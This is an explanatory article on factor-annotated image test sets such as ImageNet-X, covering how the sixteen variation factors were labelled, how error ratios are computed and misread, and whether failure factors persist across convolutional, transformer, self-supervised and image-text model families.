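# Factor-annotated test sets of real photographs, and which failure factors persist across vision model families

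## What factor labels on photographs are for

Image classification means sorting pictures into a fixed list of categories, or classes. A classifier scores a photograph for each class and returns the class with the highest score. Researchers evaluate it on a test set of photographs not used in training, counting how often its output matches the label that people gave the photograph.

Each photograph in a factor-annotated test set also has a second kind of label, which describes how it differs from a typical picture of its class. For example, the object may be unusually small, or something may be in front of it. Researchers can use these labels to sort a classifier's mistakes by kind of photograph. The main example is ImageNet-X, which covers the 50,000 test photographs that computer vision researchers use most.

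### ImageNet and accuracy

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that follows the noun hierarchy of WordNet, a lexical database of English. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues counted 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The yearly competition they describe used only 1,000 of those categories, and in most papers "ImageNet" means this smaller set. It has about 1.2 million training photographs, 50,000 validation photographs (50 for each class), and 100,000 test photographs whose labels the organisers kept private. The pictures come from Flickr and other search engines, and paid workers checked that each one showed its class. Some classes are broad and others are very narrow, such as the 120 that are breeds of dog.

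The validation photographs became the usual test set because anyone could obtain their labels. Most of the experiments in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) already used them as a test set.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of photographs for which the highest-scoring class is the labelled one. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the labelled class is among the five highest-scoring. Each error rate is 1 minus the corresponding accuracy. The competition adopted the looser top-5 measure because each photograph has only one label, even when it shows several things. A picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and the picture alone doesn't determine which of the two is the label.

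Judged by top-5 error, ImageNet classification looked almost solved years ago. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error as 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012 and 2.25% in 2017, compared with roughly 5% for a trained person. Researchers still use top-1 accuracy, which *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) calls the most commonly reported metric in visual recognition. The strongest model in that study, EVA-02, reached 91.3% against the original labels on photographs containing at least one ImageNet object. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues also judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong, so wrong labels are now about as common as the best model's mistakes.

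### What an average leaves out

The 2022 preprint that introduced ImageNet-X uses the example of a vision transformer (a type of neural network) with a top-1 accuracy of 84%. On 50,000 photographs, that is about 8,000 mistakes, but the accuracy figure doesn't show which photographs the model got wrong. The mistakes could all be on pictures taken in bad light, or they could be spread evenly over every kind of picture. An engineer who wanted to halve the mistakes would buy more night-time photographs if bad light were the problem, but would waste money doing so if the mistakes were evenly spread.

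Harder test sets give researchers another average accuracy but do not identify which factors cause the failures. ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs picked because standard models fail on them, and ImageNet-V2 is a newly collected counterpart of the ImageNet validation set.

For *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) had people describe every validation photograph, then examined a transformer's mistakes. Photographs in which the object had an unusual texture, was partly hidden or belonged to an unusual subtype of its class were a little over twice as common among the mistakes as in the whole set, while those with an unusual pose, brightness or pattern were less common. Engineers can use these differences to decide what to work on.

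### The sixteen factors

A factor of variation, or factor, is a way in which a photograph can differ from a typical picture of its class. ImageNet-X represents what is typical with three reference pictures of the class, called prototypes. Annotators saw these next to each photograph and ticked every factor that set it apart from them. The table shortens the definitions in the conference version of *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023).

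| Factor | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Pose | The object has another pose or sits elsewhere in the picture |
| Partial view | The edge of the picture cuts off part of the object |
| Object blocking | Another object hides part of it |
| Person blocking | A person or a body part hides part of it, such as a hand holding it |
| Multiple objects | At least one other prominent object is present |
| Smaller | The object takes up only a small part of the scene |
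| Larger | The object dominates the picture |
| Brighter | The light is brighter than in the prototypes |
| Darker | The light is darker than in the prototypes |
| Background | The background differs from those of the prototypes |
| Colour | The object has a different colour |
| Shape | The object has a different shape |
| Texture | The object has a different surface, like a sheared sheep |
| Pattern | The object has different markings, such as stripes |
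| Style | The whole picture is in another style, such as a sketch |
| Subcategory | The object is a distinct type within its class, such as a minivan among cars |

Most of these labels, such as "brighter" or "different background", compare a photograph with three prototypes, so an annotator shown other prototypes might choose different labels. A few, such as the two kinds of blocking that papers often group together as "occlusion", come closer to describing the photograph alone.

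Youbi Idrissi and colleagues at Meta AI released the labels for all 50,000 validation photographs and 12,000 training photographs, along with a Python package that loads them. Others have since extended the idea, including Volkov and colleagues, who marked objects that appear only as reflections or that a viewer can classify only by reading text in the picture.

### Shortcuts, and the difference between association and cause

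Factors like background matter partly because of shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. If nearly all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a network can score well by detecting grass, but it then misses a cow on a beach.

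In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but dropped to random guessing when the shapes were in other places, because it had learned position and ignored shape. A test set from the same source as the training data cannot expose this shortcut, because the shortcut works there too.

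Factor labels can help catch shortcuts in real photographs, but they don't show which factor caused a particular mistake. The sample annotation form for ImageNet-X shows a cow in the water at a beach. If a model misclassifies the photograph, the "background" label fits the explanation that the model relies on grass to recognise cows. But the annotator also ticked pose, partial view, object blocking, smaller and colour, so the model may instead have failed because the cow was too far away.

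Even with thousands of photographs, factor labels can show only that a factor is associated with error, not that it causes the error, because factors tend to occur together. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that colour tends to go with pattern, and shape with subcategory. Factors also vary by class. Photographs of dogs are labelled for pose and background more often than other photographs, and for pattern and colour less often. A factor can therefore be common among mistakes because it makes recognition harder, because it occurs with another factor that does, or because it is frequent in classes that models confuse anyway.

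The ImageNet-X papers mostly describe factors as "associated with" mistakes, but in places they suggest causes. Their stated aim is to learn *why* models fail, and the appendix treats the high error on unusual textures as confirmation that networks are biased towards texture. That bias is a claim about what a network relies on, and the evidence for it comes from altered pictures, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, which standard networks classify as an elephant. A network with this bias would be expected to fail often on sheared sheep, but the same failures would occur if sheared sheep were hard for some other reason.

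### Photographs and controlled pictures

To find the cause of a model's error, a researcher has to change one thing in the image, leave the rest alone and see whether the model's answer changes. Corrupted and synthetic test sets work this way. ImageNet-C applies algorithmic corruptions to existing photographs, so the same picture is available with and without the corruption. Rendered scenes allow more kinds of change.

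Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026), in *MAPS*, collected 2,618 three-dimensional models of objects from 560 ImageNet classes and wrote software that renders them under nine independent settings (four for the camera, three for the light, and the hue and saturation of the background). They rendered 5,000 pictures of each object they tested and ran 20 convolutional and transformer models on them. Camera distance and elevation were the main factors in the failures of nearly every model, regardless of its ImageNet accuracy. Because the software varies distance separately from the other eight settings, those settings can't explain its effect. Galella and colleagues write that such factors are "inherently entangled" in natural photographs.

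This control comes with limitations. Their collection covers only about 13% of ImageNet's mammal classes, and 5 of its 118 dog breeds (by their count), because good 3D models of animals such as whippets are scarce. Backgrounds that vary in hue and saturation are also very different from real settings such as a beach. And rendered scenes can't be used to measure how often a difficulty occurs in the pictures that people take.

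Factor labels on real photographs show which factors go with errors in natural pictures and how common each factor is there, while a controlled set shows how a particular change affects a model's answer. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared ImageNet-X with eleven other extensions of ImageNet and found that only ImageNet-X had human labels for many factors on the whole validation set. Such labels are a good starting point for finding which factors to investigate, but the renderer is better for testing a factor that is already suspected, such as camera distance.

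### Model families

The claim at issue concerns very different model families, meaning groups of models that share an architecture, a learning method or a similar amount of training data.

Convolutional networks, such as the standard example ResNet-50, apply small learned filters at every position in the picture in each layer. Vision transformers (ViT) cut the picture into patches and exchange information between every pair of patches. The two have similar average accuracy. Among models trained on ImageNet alone, *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0% for its best transformer and 85.5% for the best earlier convolutional model.

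Supervised training uses pictures with class labels. Self-supervised methods such as SimCLR and DINO use unlabelled pictures. The network learns, for instance, to give similar internal descriptions to two differently cropped and recoloured copies of one photograph. Researchers then train a classifier on top with ordinary labels. Image-text training, which OpenAI's CLIP made popular, uses pictures paired with captions. The trained model classifies a photograph by finding the class name that fits it best, so it can work without any ImageNet labels. SigLIP 2, a newer model of this kind, reached 85.8% in the tests by Volkov and colleagues.

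Other models differ mainly in the size of their pretraining set, the data they learn from before they are adapted to the 1,000 classes. This may be the full ImageNet of 14 million pictures or a far larger collection from the web. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3% for a model pretrained on industry-scale data, with only a linear classifier added on top.

Robustness interventions are changes to training meant to make a model less fragile. CutMix pastes a piece of one training photograph into another, AdvProp adds pictures altered to fool the network, and AutoAugment searches for useful distortions.

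The model families overlap. The version of DINO that Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared with ViT is both self-supervised and a transformer, so a difference between "self-supervised models" and "convolutional networks" could come from either the training method or the architecture.

### The question

Factor labels on photographs help researchers tell whether better models stop failing on the kinds of picture that earlier models got wrong, or fail less often but with their errors spread across those kinds in the same proportions.

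Accuracy on the hard pictures does not show whether a model has overcome a specific weakness or only improved overall. Suppose an old model misses 30% of all photographs and 60% of those with an unusual texture, and a new one misses 10% of all photographs. If the new model misses 20% of the textured ones, its accuracy on them has doubled, from 40% to 80%, but its error rate on them is still twice its overall rate. If it misses 10% of them, the weakness is gone. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues point out that a model with 100% accuracy overall has 100% on every factor, so general progress raises accuracy on all of them. They therefore compare error ratios, the error rate on a factor divided by the overall error rate, and found that these ratios were mostly the same across 2,200 models.

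Geirhos and colleagues warned in 2020 that shortcuts survive in very large datasets, which gives some reason to expect old weaknesses to persist. But models that learn from different material can also have different weaknesses, so persistence was not guaranteed. On 284 photographs that require reading, Volkov and colleagues found that SigLIP 2 scored 7.4 percentage points above its accuracy on all single-label photographs, while EfficientNetV2, a convolutional network that learned from class labels, scored 6.7 points below its own. The second gap amounts to about 19 photographs, so its exact size means little, but the two models' accuracy does shift in opposite directions.

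## Labelling the factors in an existing test set

To compute an error ratio for "unusual texture", someone must first decide which photographs have an unusual texture. The ImageNet-X annotators ticked 118,203 boxes across the 50,000 validation photographs.

### Three prototypes per class

It is hard to judge from one photograph whether a pose is unusual, so Youbi Idrissi and colleagues put three prototypes next to every photograph. The prototypes for each class were the pictures that ResNet-50 classified correctly with the highest predicted probability. Choosing them this way takes very little work for 1,000 classes, and people don't have to agree on what a typical example of each class looks like.

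To support this choice, they report that 115 models more accurate than ResNet-50 average 99.4% accuracy on the prototypes, and conclude that all good models seem to agree on them. This accuracy shows that the prototypes are easy pictures. But a model can classify a picture correctly without ranking it among the three it is most confident about, so a transformer might have picked other prototypes, with other poses and backgrounds.

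"Pose" in ImageNet-X therefore means a pose unlike those in the photographs ResNet-50 classifies most confidently. If its three most confident predictions for a dog breed were all for portraits of the head, a photograph of the whole dog standing up would get the label, although few people would call that pose unusual. This definition may help in finding shortcuts. If a network recognises cows by grass, its most confident predictions will be for cows on grass, so "background" will mark the photographs of cows without grass. The definition is less suitable for comparing model families, because ResNet-50 belongs to one of them.

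### The form

After ticking the factors, the annotator writes a short description and then gives the main difference in one word.

On the sample form, the annotator ticked six of the sixteen boxes for the photograph of the cow at the beach. The description is "cow in water at the beach", and the field for a one-word answer contains two answers, "beach, far-away".

The written answers support the "background" and "smaller" ticks. "Partial view" and "object blocking" are less clear-cut. If water hides a cow's legs, one annotator might tick "object blocking", another "partial view", and a third both. The boxes also don't record degree, so a cow slightly smaller than the prototypes gets the same tick as a tiny one on the horizon.

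The description can record differences that fit none of the boxes, and Youbi Idrissi and colleagues later used it to choose the top factor. They used the one-word answers to check whether sixteen factors were enough. They found that the most frequent answers (they call them the top 20, but print 19) all fit one of the sixteen. For example, "top-view", "facing-left" and "low-angle" belong to pose, and "blue" and "brown" to colour.

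This is a fairly weak check. The annotators wrote their word right after going through the sixteen boxes, so the list may have shaped their answers. Looking only at frequent answers also misses differences that are rare but hard for models, such as an object visible only in a mirror. Even among the frequent answers, "person" is ambiguous because it could mean person blocking, multiple objects or a changed background.

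### One annotator per photograph

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained the annotators and had several people review a subset of the photographs, then had one person label each photograph. They don't report the size of the subset or how often the reviewers agreed.

Without an agreement figure, a reader can't tell how much a factor label depends on the photograph and how much on the annotator. The figure also needs to correct for chance agreement, which is high when a factor is very common or very rare. Two annotators who each ticked pose on a random 80% of photographs would agree on 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and two who each ticked object blocking on a random 0.4% would agree on more than 99%. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by 1 minus the agreement expected by chance. It is 0 for random ticking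 and 1 for perfect agreement. A dataset of this kind needs one value for each factor.

Mistaken labels distort the results most for rare factors. Annotators marked object blocking on 219 of the 50,000 photographs. If they marked it wrongly on one photograph in 500, about 100 of those 219 labels would be wrong, and an error ratio computed from them would probably be closer to 1 than it should be.

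A replication of ImageNet's class labelling gives some idea of how far one person's answer can be trusted. *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023) repeated the labelling procedure for the training set but, because of its budget, used one annotator per picture instead of the original ten. The annotators saw the original pictures mixed with new ones from Flickr and clicked on those that contained the class. They selected 86.7% of the originals. Some of the other 13% may have been mislabelled originally, but "does this picture contain a teapot?" is also a much easier question than "does this teapot have a different texture?"

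### From all the ticks to one top factor

The annotators ticked an average of 2.4 factors per validation photograph, including pose on 80% of the photographs and background on 71%. The comparison makes such high rates likely, since few photographs share a background with three others. But a label that applies to four pictures in five does little to separate hard pictures from easy ones. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues therefore kept a single top factor for each photograph, meant to capture the main change, and used it for their main analysis.

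They used software to choose one factor for each photograph. A language model from spaCy, a text-processing library, turned the annotator's description and each factor the annotator had ticked into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. They kept the factor whose embedding was closest to that of the description. For the cow, "cow in water at the beach" would presumably be closest to background among the six ticked factors, so the photograph would count once, under background, instead of under all six.

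The table gives the counts Youbi Idrissi and colleagues published for the validation photographs, with percentages calculated from those counts. The last column covers the 12,000 training photographs they also had labelled.

| Factor | All-factor labels | Top factor | Ticks kept as top factor | Ticked, validation | Ticked, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 39,862 | 15,031 | 38% | 80% | 86% |
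| Background | 35,467 | 14,743 | 42% | 71% | 80% |
| Pattern | 15,401 | 5,938 | 39% | 31% | 57% |
| Colour | 12,995 | 6,138 | 47% | 26% | 31% |
| Subcategory | 3,606 | 586 | 16% | 7.2% | 6.0% |
| Smaller | 2,866 | 1,449 | 51% | 5.7% | 9.9% |
| Shape | 1,889 | 675 | 36% | 3.8% | 4.3% |
| Multiple objects | 1,837 | 41 | 2% | 3.7% | 3.9% |
| Partial view | 1,504 | 640 | 43% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Texture | 878 | 283 | 32% | 1.8% | 2.4% |
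| Style | 574 | 44 | 8% | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| Darker | 515 | 123 | 24% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Larger | 390 | 151 | 39% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Object blocking | 219 | 80 | 37% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Person blocking | 105 | 60 | 57% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Brighter | 95 | 45 | 47% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Pose, background, pattern or colour is the top factor in 91% of the photographs that have a top factor. Five factors have 80 photographs or fewer each, so their error ratios are imprecise.

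The share of ticks that the reduction keeps also varies widely between factors. About half of the ticks for smaller remain as top factors, but only 44 of 574 for style and 41 of 1,837 for multiple objects. In the training photographs, only 5 of 462 remain for multiple objects. Annotators may have found a second object less important than a new background, but the text comparison could produce the same result. Someone who notices a second object is likely to write down what it is, say a spoon, and "spoon" is not close in meaning to "multiple objects". If the text comparison is the cause, the 41 that remain are not a typical sample, because they were picked for the wording of their descriptions.

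Sample records on the PyPI page for the Python package *ImagenetX* show how this step works in practice. The annotator of one photograph ticked background, larger and pose, and wrote "close up of a pan fried sea bass". The top factor is larger, which fits. The photograph's class, number 762, is "restaurant", so the prototypes presumably showed restaurants, but none of the sixteen boxes lets an annotator report that the picture shows a fish instead. Another photograph, described as "the bridge is brown", has pose as its top factor, which makes sense only alongside the one-word answer, "rare view". A "sepia image of tiger", which the annotator also called "digitally altered", has colour as its top factor, though the definition of style seems to fit at least as well.

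The package has separate files for all-factor labels and top factors, and the page's example loads a table with one factor per photograph. Anyone running an analysis should check which file they have loaded, because pose covers 39,862 photographs in the all-factor labels and 15,031 in the top factors.

### The photographs without a top factor

The top-factor counts add up to 46,027, so 3,973 validation photographs, about 8%, have no top factor. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues don't explain this.

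The validation photographs without a top factor are probably not mostly the 3,000 prototypes, although prototypes could lack one because they have nothing to differ from. The training counts add up to 11,229 of 12,000, which leaves 771 photographs (6%) without a top factor. Those 12,000 are a random sample of the 1.2 million training photographs, so they would include almost no prototypes, wherever the prototypes came from. Whatever left those 771 without a top factor probably explains most of the validation gap too.

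The annotators may have ticked nothing on these photographs, or the text comparison may have failed, for example because a description was missing. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues write that very few photographs have no ticks at all, which suggests the text comparison failed, though they might consider 8% few. Anyone can check by matching the two released validation files by file name and counting the photographs that have ticks but no top factor. This is worth doing before computing any ratios, because an analyst has to decide whether to include these photographs in the overall error rate.

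### Two rounds of labelling compared

Some factors are much more common in the training photographs than in the validation photographs, although Youbi Idrissi and colleagues conclude that the two sets have similar distributions of factors. Annotators ticked pattern on 57% of the training photographs and 31% of the validation photographs. With samples this large, the gap is more than 50 times its standard error, so chance can't explain it. Style is also more than twice as common in the training photographs, and smaller is nearly twice as common. Several other factors do have similar rates in both sets. Annotators ticked partial view on 3.0% of each, and the rates for shape and multiple objects are close.

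The statistical test they cite for the similarity doesn't support it. The null hypothesis of a chi-squared test is that two sets of counts come from the same distribution, and a small p-value is a reason to reject it. They write that "we cannot reject the null hypothesis that the two distributions differ", with p < 0.01. This has the null hypothesis backwards, and a p-value below 0.01 would indicate that the distributions differ. The published counts also suggest that they differ.

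The photographs themselves probably don't differ this much, since both sets come from the same collection, so a change in the labelling is a better explanation. The form for the training photographs was slightly different, with separate boxes for pose and location, which Youbi Idrissi and colleagues later merged. They may also have used different annotators, or given other instructions about what counts as a different pattern. The comparison is the closest thing to a reliability test that the published counts allow, and the pattern label does badly on it. A researcher who labels another set of photographs and finds "more pattern" there than in ImageNet could be measuring only a difference between annotators.

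The validation labels are still useful for comparing models. Every model is tested on the same 50,000 photographs with the same labels, so a quirk of the annotators can't by itself make two models look alike on a factor where they differ a lot. It does make the factor's meaning less clear, and it usually shrinks the measured difference between photographs with the factor and those without it.

### Labels from vision-language models

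Vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about a picture, could fill in such a form at far lower cost. Studies of other labelling tasks give some idea of how closely their labels would match people's.

*DifFRACT* (2026), a study of the inner workings of image generators, had people label generated pictures and then had a vision-language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, label them too. In four of the five experiments with three annotators, the model agreed with an individual annotator about as often as two annotators agreed with each other. In the experiments with a single annotator, agreement was 81% to 99.7% on colour and negation, 72% on counting objects, and only 63% on whether a change to the generator had removed a reflection. In one set of 85 pictures, the annotator judged the reflection gone in 44 and the model in 16.

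For factor labels, the effect on the study's conclusions matters more. With the model's labels, every comparison in the main results table kept its direction, but one colour gap shrank from 7.9 to 2.5 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. Machine-made factor labels might similarly keep the factors in roughly the same order but change the size of the error ratios. However, the study used generated pictures, and its questions were narrower than a factor question such as "is the texture different from these three?"

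Disagreement between people also makes labelling harder. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) tested annotators and vision-language models on whether a picture supported a sentence, and on a text-only version of the task. The annotators mostly remained confident even when they disagreed, which suggests that they had settled on different readings rather than guessing. The models matched the spread of human answers less well with pictures than with text, and their uncertainty was only weakly related to people's. So a builder can't rely on a model's uncertainty to find the photographs that need a second human opinion.

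Another risk is that vision-language models, which contain image networks much like the ones under test, may fail on the same photographs. If the labelling model overlooks half-hidden objects in the pictures that classifiers get wrong, it will apply the object-blocking label mostly to the easy cases, and occlusion will look less harmful than it is. High average agreement with people wouldn't rule this out, so agreement has to be measured on photographs that classifiers misclassify as well as on those they get right.

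### Choices for a new set

A builder who keeps the prototype method can make it less dependent on ResNet-50 by choosing prototypes that several model families classify with high confidence, or by having people pick them. Publishing the prototypes is just as useful, because without them nobody can tell what "different pose" means for a given class.

Some factors can be measured without asking a person to compare photographs with prototypes. *ReImageNet*, a relabelled ImageNet on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, includes boxes drawn around objects. Dividing the area of a box by the area of the picture gives the object's relative size, and an analyst can set the threshold for "small" afterwards and see whether the results depend on it. Software can also measure the brightness inside the box. Pose, texture and subcategory still need labels from a person, or from a model that the builder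 has checked against people.

The number of annotators depends mostly on money. In the *Neglected Free Lunch* replication, one annotator per picture for ImageNet's training set cost $24,000, so ten would have cost about $240,000. The ImageNet-X form takes longer than the clicking done there, but the validation set is 25 times smaller. If a second annotator for every photograph is still too expensive, a reasonable substitute is a random sample plus every photograph with a tick for a rare factor. The addition is needed because a random 5,000 photographs would include only about 22 with object blocking. The second annotator can find wrong ticks in the extra photographs but needs the random sample to find missed ones. Computing kappa then requires weighting the photographs to undo the oversampling.

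Annotators could also mark the main difference among the boxes they ticked, which would take one more click and make the text comparison unnecessary. All the ticks are still worth keeping, so that others can check whether a finding depends on reducing them to one factor. The form should stay the same for every photograph, and if it has to change, some photographs should be annotated with both versions.

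The size of the set matters most for the rare factors. Only 219 of 50,000 photographs had object blocking, so a set of a few thousand would have a couple of dozen at best. Someone who mainly wants to study occlusion will have to collect pictures of partly hidden objects, but then cannot use that set to estimate how often occlusion occurs in ordinary photographs.

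## Turning factor labels into an error profile

Computing an error profile requires the model's predicted class, the correct class and the factor labels for each validation photograph. The rest is counting, so an analyst can profile a model from its saved predictions, without access to the model.

### Factor accuracy and the error ratio

Suppose a model misclassifies E of N photographs. Of the n photographs that carry some factor, it misclassifies e. Its factor accuracy is then 1 − e/n, and its overall accuracy is 1 − E/N. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues divide one error rate by the other:

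error ratio = (1 − factor accuracy) / (1 − overall accuracy) = (e/n) / (E/N)

Swapping E and n gives the same number in another form:

error ratio = (e/E) / (n/N)

Here e/E is the factor's share among the model's errors, and n/N is its share among all photographs. An error ratio of 2 for texture means that photographs with an unusual texture are twice as common among the model's errors as in the whole set, so the model fails on them twice as often as on photographs in general.

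Youbi Idrissi and colleagues use a vision transformer with 84% accuracy as their example. Its ratio for texture is about 2.1, so it must misclassify about 34% (2.1 × 16%) of the 283 photographs whose top factor is texture, or about 95. Those 95 are 1.2% of its roughly 8,000 mistakes, while the 283 are 0.57% of all photographs, and dividing 1.2 by 0.57 gives 2.1 again.

A model whose errors are spread evenly has a ratio of 1 on every factor. The ratios don't measure how many errors a model makes, so a model with 50% accuracy on every factor has the same profile as one with 99%.

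### Two conventions under one name

Some papers and figures report the excess, the error ratio minus 1. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues give the transformer's error ratios for texture, occlusion and subcategory as 2.02 to 2.11 in their main text. Their appendix gives the same results as +1.02 to +1.11, and some of its plots show the excess but are captioned as error ratios.

In *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023) labelled household photographs with the same sixteen factors. They define a factor's "error ratio" as its excess frequency among mistakes compared with its overall frequency, divided by its overall frequency. They write that an error ratio of 2x means a factor is "2x more likely" among mistakes than overall, but by their formula it would be 3 times as likely. Likewise, their value of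 +7.2 for texture on sofas means texture is 8.2 times as common among the errors as overall.

This mix-up is most misleading for values near 1. Gustafson and colleagues report that the image-text model CLIP has its largest value, +0.88, for texture. A reader who took 0.88 for a ratio would conclude that unusual textures are easier than average for CLIP, but the ratio is 1.88, so they are harder.

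A negative value must be an excess, because a ratio cannot go below 0. The lowest possible excess, −1, means that none of the model's mistakes carried the factor. If all the values are positive, the reader has to tell the two measures apart from the formula or from the paper's stated score for a robust model (1 for the ratio, 0 for the excess).

### How high a ratio can go

A model cannot get more than 100% of a group wrong, so its error ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by its overall error rate. For the transformer, the limit is 1/0.16, or 6.25. For a model with 40% accuracy, it is 1.67, so that model could not reach the transformer's 2.1 on texture even if it misclassified every photograph in the texture group. This limit may partly explain cases where an old, weak model appears to have a flatter profile than a new one.

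A factor's share among the errors cannot exceed 100%, so the ratio also cannot exceed 1 divided by the share of photographs that carry the factor. With all-factor labels, the ratio for any model is at most 1.25 for pose (ticked on 80% of the photographs) and 1.41 for background (71%). With top factors, pose covers only 30% of the photographs, so its limit rises to 3.3.

A common factor can thus have a ratio close to 1 even when a model's error rate is much higher with the factor than without it. Suppose a model gets 17% of the photographs with a pose tick wrong and 12% of those without one. Its overall error rate is 16%, so its ratio for pose is only 1.06, but its error rate is 42% higher on photographs with the tick than on those without it. Comparing each group with its complement, meaning all the photographs without the factor, shows this difference. *Detection and Validation of Hidden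 Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) makes this comparison for groups of patients. For a factor as rare as texture, the choice of comparison hardly matters, because nearly all photographs are in the complement.

The limit also helps identify ratios that rest on almost no data. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues give ratios within 17 groups of related classes, such as birds or vessels. For ResNet-50 on birds, object blocking, person blocking and shape all have a ratio of 11.9. Such close agreement is unlikely unless the model misclassified every bird photograph with any of those labels. In that case, all three ratios are at the limit, and the model's error rate on birds is 1/11.9, or about 8%.

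There are probably very few such photographs. For object blocking on birds, the ratio is 12.9 for the self-supervised transformer DINO, 5.7 for SimCLR and 0.0 for the supervised transformer. The first two also equal those models' ratios for shape, so they look like limits too. A single photograph that three models got wrong and one got right would produce this pattern.

### Why one ratio falls only if another rises

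Each photograph has at most one top factor, so the top-factor groups and the group of photographs without a top factor cover the whole set without overlap. A group's ratio times its share of the photographs is its share of the errors, and these shares of the errors add up to 1. The average of the ratios, weighted by the groups' shares of the photographs, is therefore always 1.

In the ratio table on the PyPI page of the *ImageNet-X* package, the transformer has a ratio of 0.74 for pose. Pose is the top factor for 30% of the photographs, so the ratios for the other 70% must average 1.11. If a new way of training lowered the ratio for one factor, at least one other ratio would have to rise, even if the model became more accurate on every kind of photograph. A rise in the other ratios is therefore not enough to show that a training change that helps with one factor "hurts" others.

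When one factor's ratio falls, how much the others have to rise depends on how common that factor is. Halving the texture ratio from 2.1 to 1.05 would raise the rest by an average of only 0.006, because texture is the top factor in so few photographs. A rise of 0.2 in another factor's ratio would need another explanation. Changes to the pose or background ratio shift the rest of the profile much more.

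The rule can also help check a computation. With the published top-factor counts, the package's ratios average 1.000 for each of DINO, ResNet-50 and SimCLR over the 46,027 photographs that have a top factor. The package therefore probably leaves the other 3,973 photographs out of the overall error rate. They could instead be almost exactly as hard as average for all three models, but that seems less likely, since chance alone would usually move the ratio of a group that size by a few hundredths. An analyst who includes them may get slightly different ratios from the published ones.

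With all-factor labels the rule no longer holds, because a photograph with three ticks counts three times. The weighted average then equals the mean number of ticks on misclassified photographs divided by the mean number on all photographs (2.4). If misclassified photographs tend to have more ticks, most ratios can be above 1.

### Ratios that rise while a model improves

Suppose 90% of the photographs in a test set belong to group A and 10% to a harder group B, and a new model beats the old one on both groups.

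| | Old error rate | New error rate | Old ratio | New ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 15% | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Group B | 40% | 38% | 1.82 | 2.20 |
| All photographs | 22% | 17.3% | 1 | 1 |

The new model makes fewer mistakes on group B, but B's ratio goes up because the error rate on group A fell by a larger proportion. A ratio can also fall while a model gets worse. If the error rate had risen from 20% to 30% on A and from 40% to 42% on B, B's ratio would have dropped to 1.35.

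The gap in percentage points can shrink even as the ratio rises. If the new model had reduced A's error rate to 10% and B's to 25%, the gap between B and the overall error rate would have shrunk from 18 points to 13.5, while B's ratio would have risen to 2.17. Whether the weakness got smaller then depends on whether the reader cares about the number of failures or how they are distributed.

This arises with real models. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared six sizes of EfficientNet, a convolutional network, and report that the ratios grow with model size, most of all at the largest size. The ratios of the top-factor groups can't all have grown, because their average is fixed, so some must have fallen or stayed the same. Larger EfficientNets are usually more accurate, so the growth may only mean that accuracy improved faster on easy photographs than on hard ones. The accuracy for each factor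 would show whether the larger models did better or worse on the hard photographs.

### What the hard factors add up to

A high ratio means that a model is weak on a group of photographs, but the group may be too small to account for many of its mistakes. The table uses the transformer's ratios from the package, which differ a little from those in the paper (texture is 2.04 instead of about 2.1). Each group's share of errors is its ratio multiplied by its share of the photographs. The last column gives an estimate, based on the 16% error rate, of how many more mistakes the model makes on each group than it would at its average rate.

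| Top factor | Photographs | Error ratio | Share of errors | Extra mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 14,743 | 1.09 | 32% | +215 |
| Pose | 15,031 | 0.74 | 22% | −624 |
| Colour | 6,138 | 1.15 | 14% | +149 |
| Pattern | 5,938 | 0.86 | 10% | −131 |
| Smaller | 1,449 | 1.64 | 4.8% | +149 |
| Subcategory | 586 | 2.02 | 2.4% | +95 |
| Texture | 283 | 2.04 | 1.2% | +47 |
| Object blocking | 80 | 1.99 | 0.3% | +13 |

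Photographs labeled with texture, subcategory or object blocking account for about 4% of the transformer's errors. If the model did as well on those photographs as it does on average, it would make about 155 fewer mistakes, and its accuracy would rise from 84% to 84.3%. Unusual backgrounds have an error ratio of only 1.09, but they produce more extra mistakes than the three hardest factors combined.

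Reducing errors from the factors at the top of the ranking would therefore do little to raise a model's ImageNet score. How much these factors matter depends on the photographs the model is used on. Objects on a sorting belt often lie on top of each other, so object blocking may occur in half of the pictures from a camera above it. If blocking doubled the error rate, those pictures would account for most of the model's errors.

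The 4% also depends on whether photographs are labelled by top factor or by all factors. Annotators marked texture, subcategory or object blocking 4,703 times in total, but only 949 photographs have one of the three as their top factor. If the ratios stayed near 2 with all-factor labels, the three could account for up to 19% of the errors, or less if some photographs have more than one of these marks. The claim that "most mistakes come from texture and occlusion" would be wrong under either labelling.

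### Intervals for small groups

The ratio for object blocking comes from 80 photographs, and the transformer got about 27 of them wrong. Another 80 photographs of partly hidden objects would have given a somewhat different number. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty but does not account for errors in the labels.

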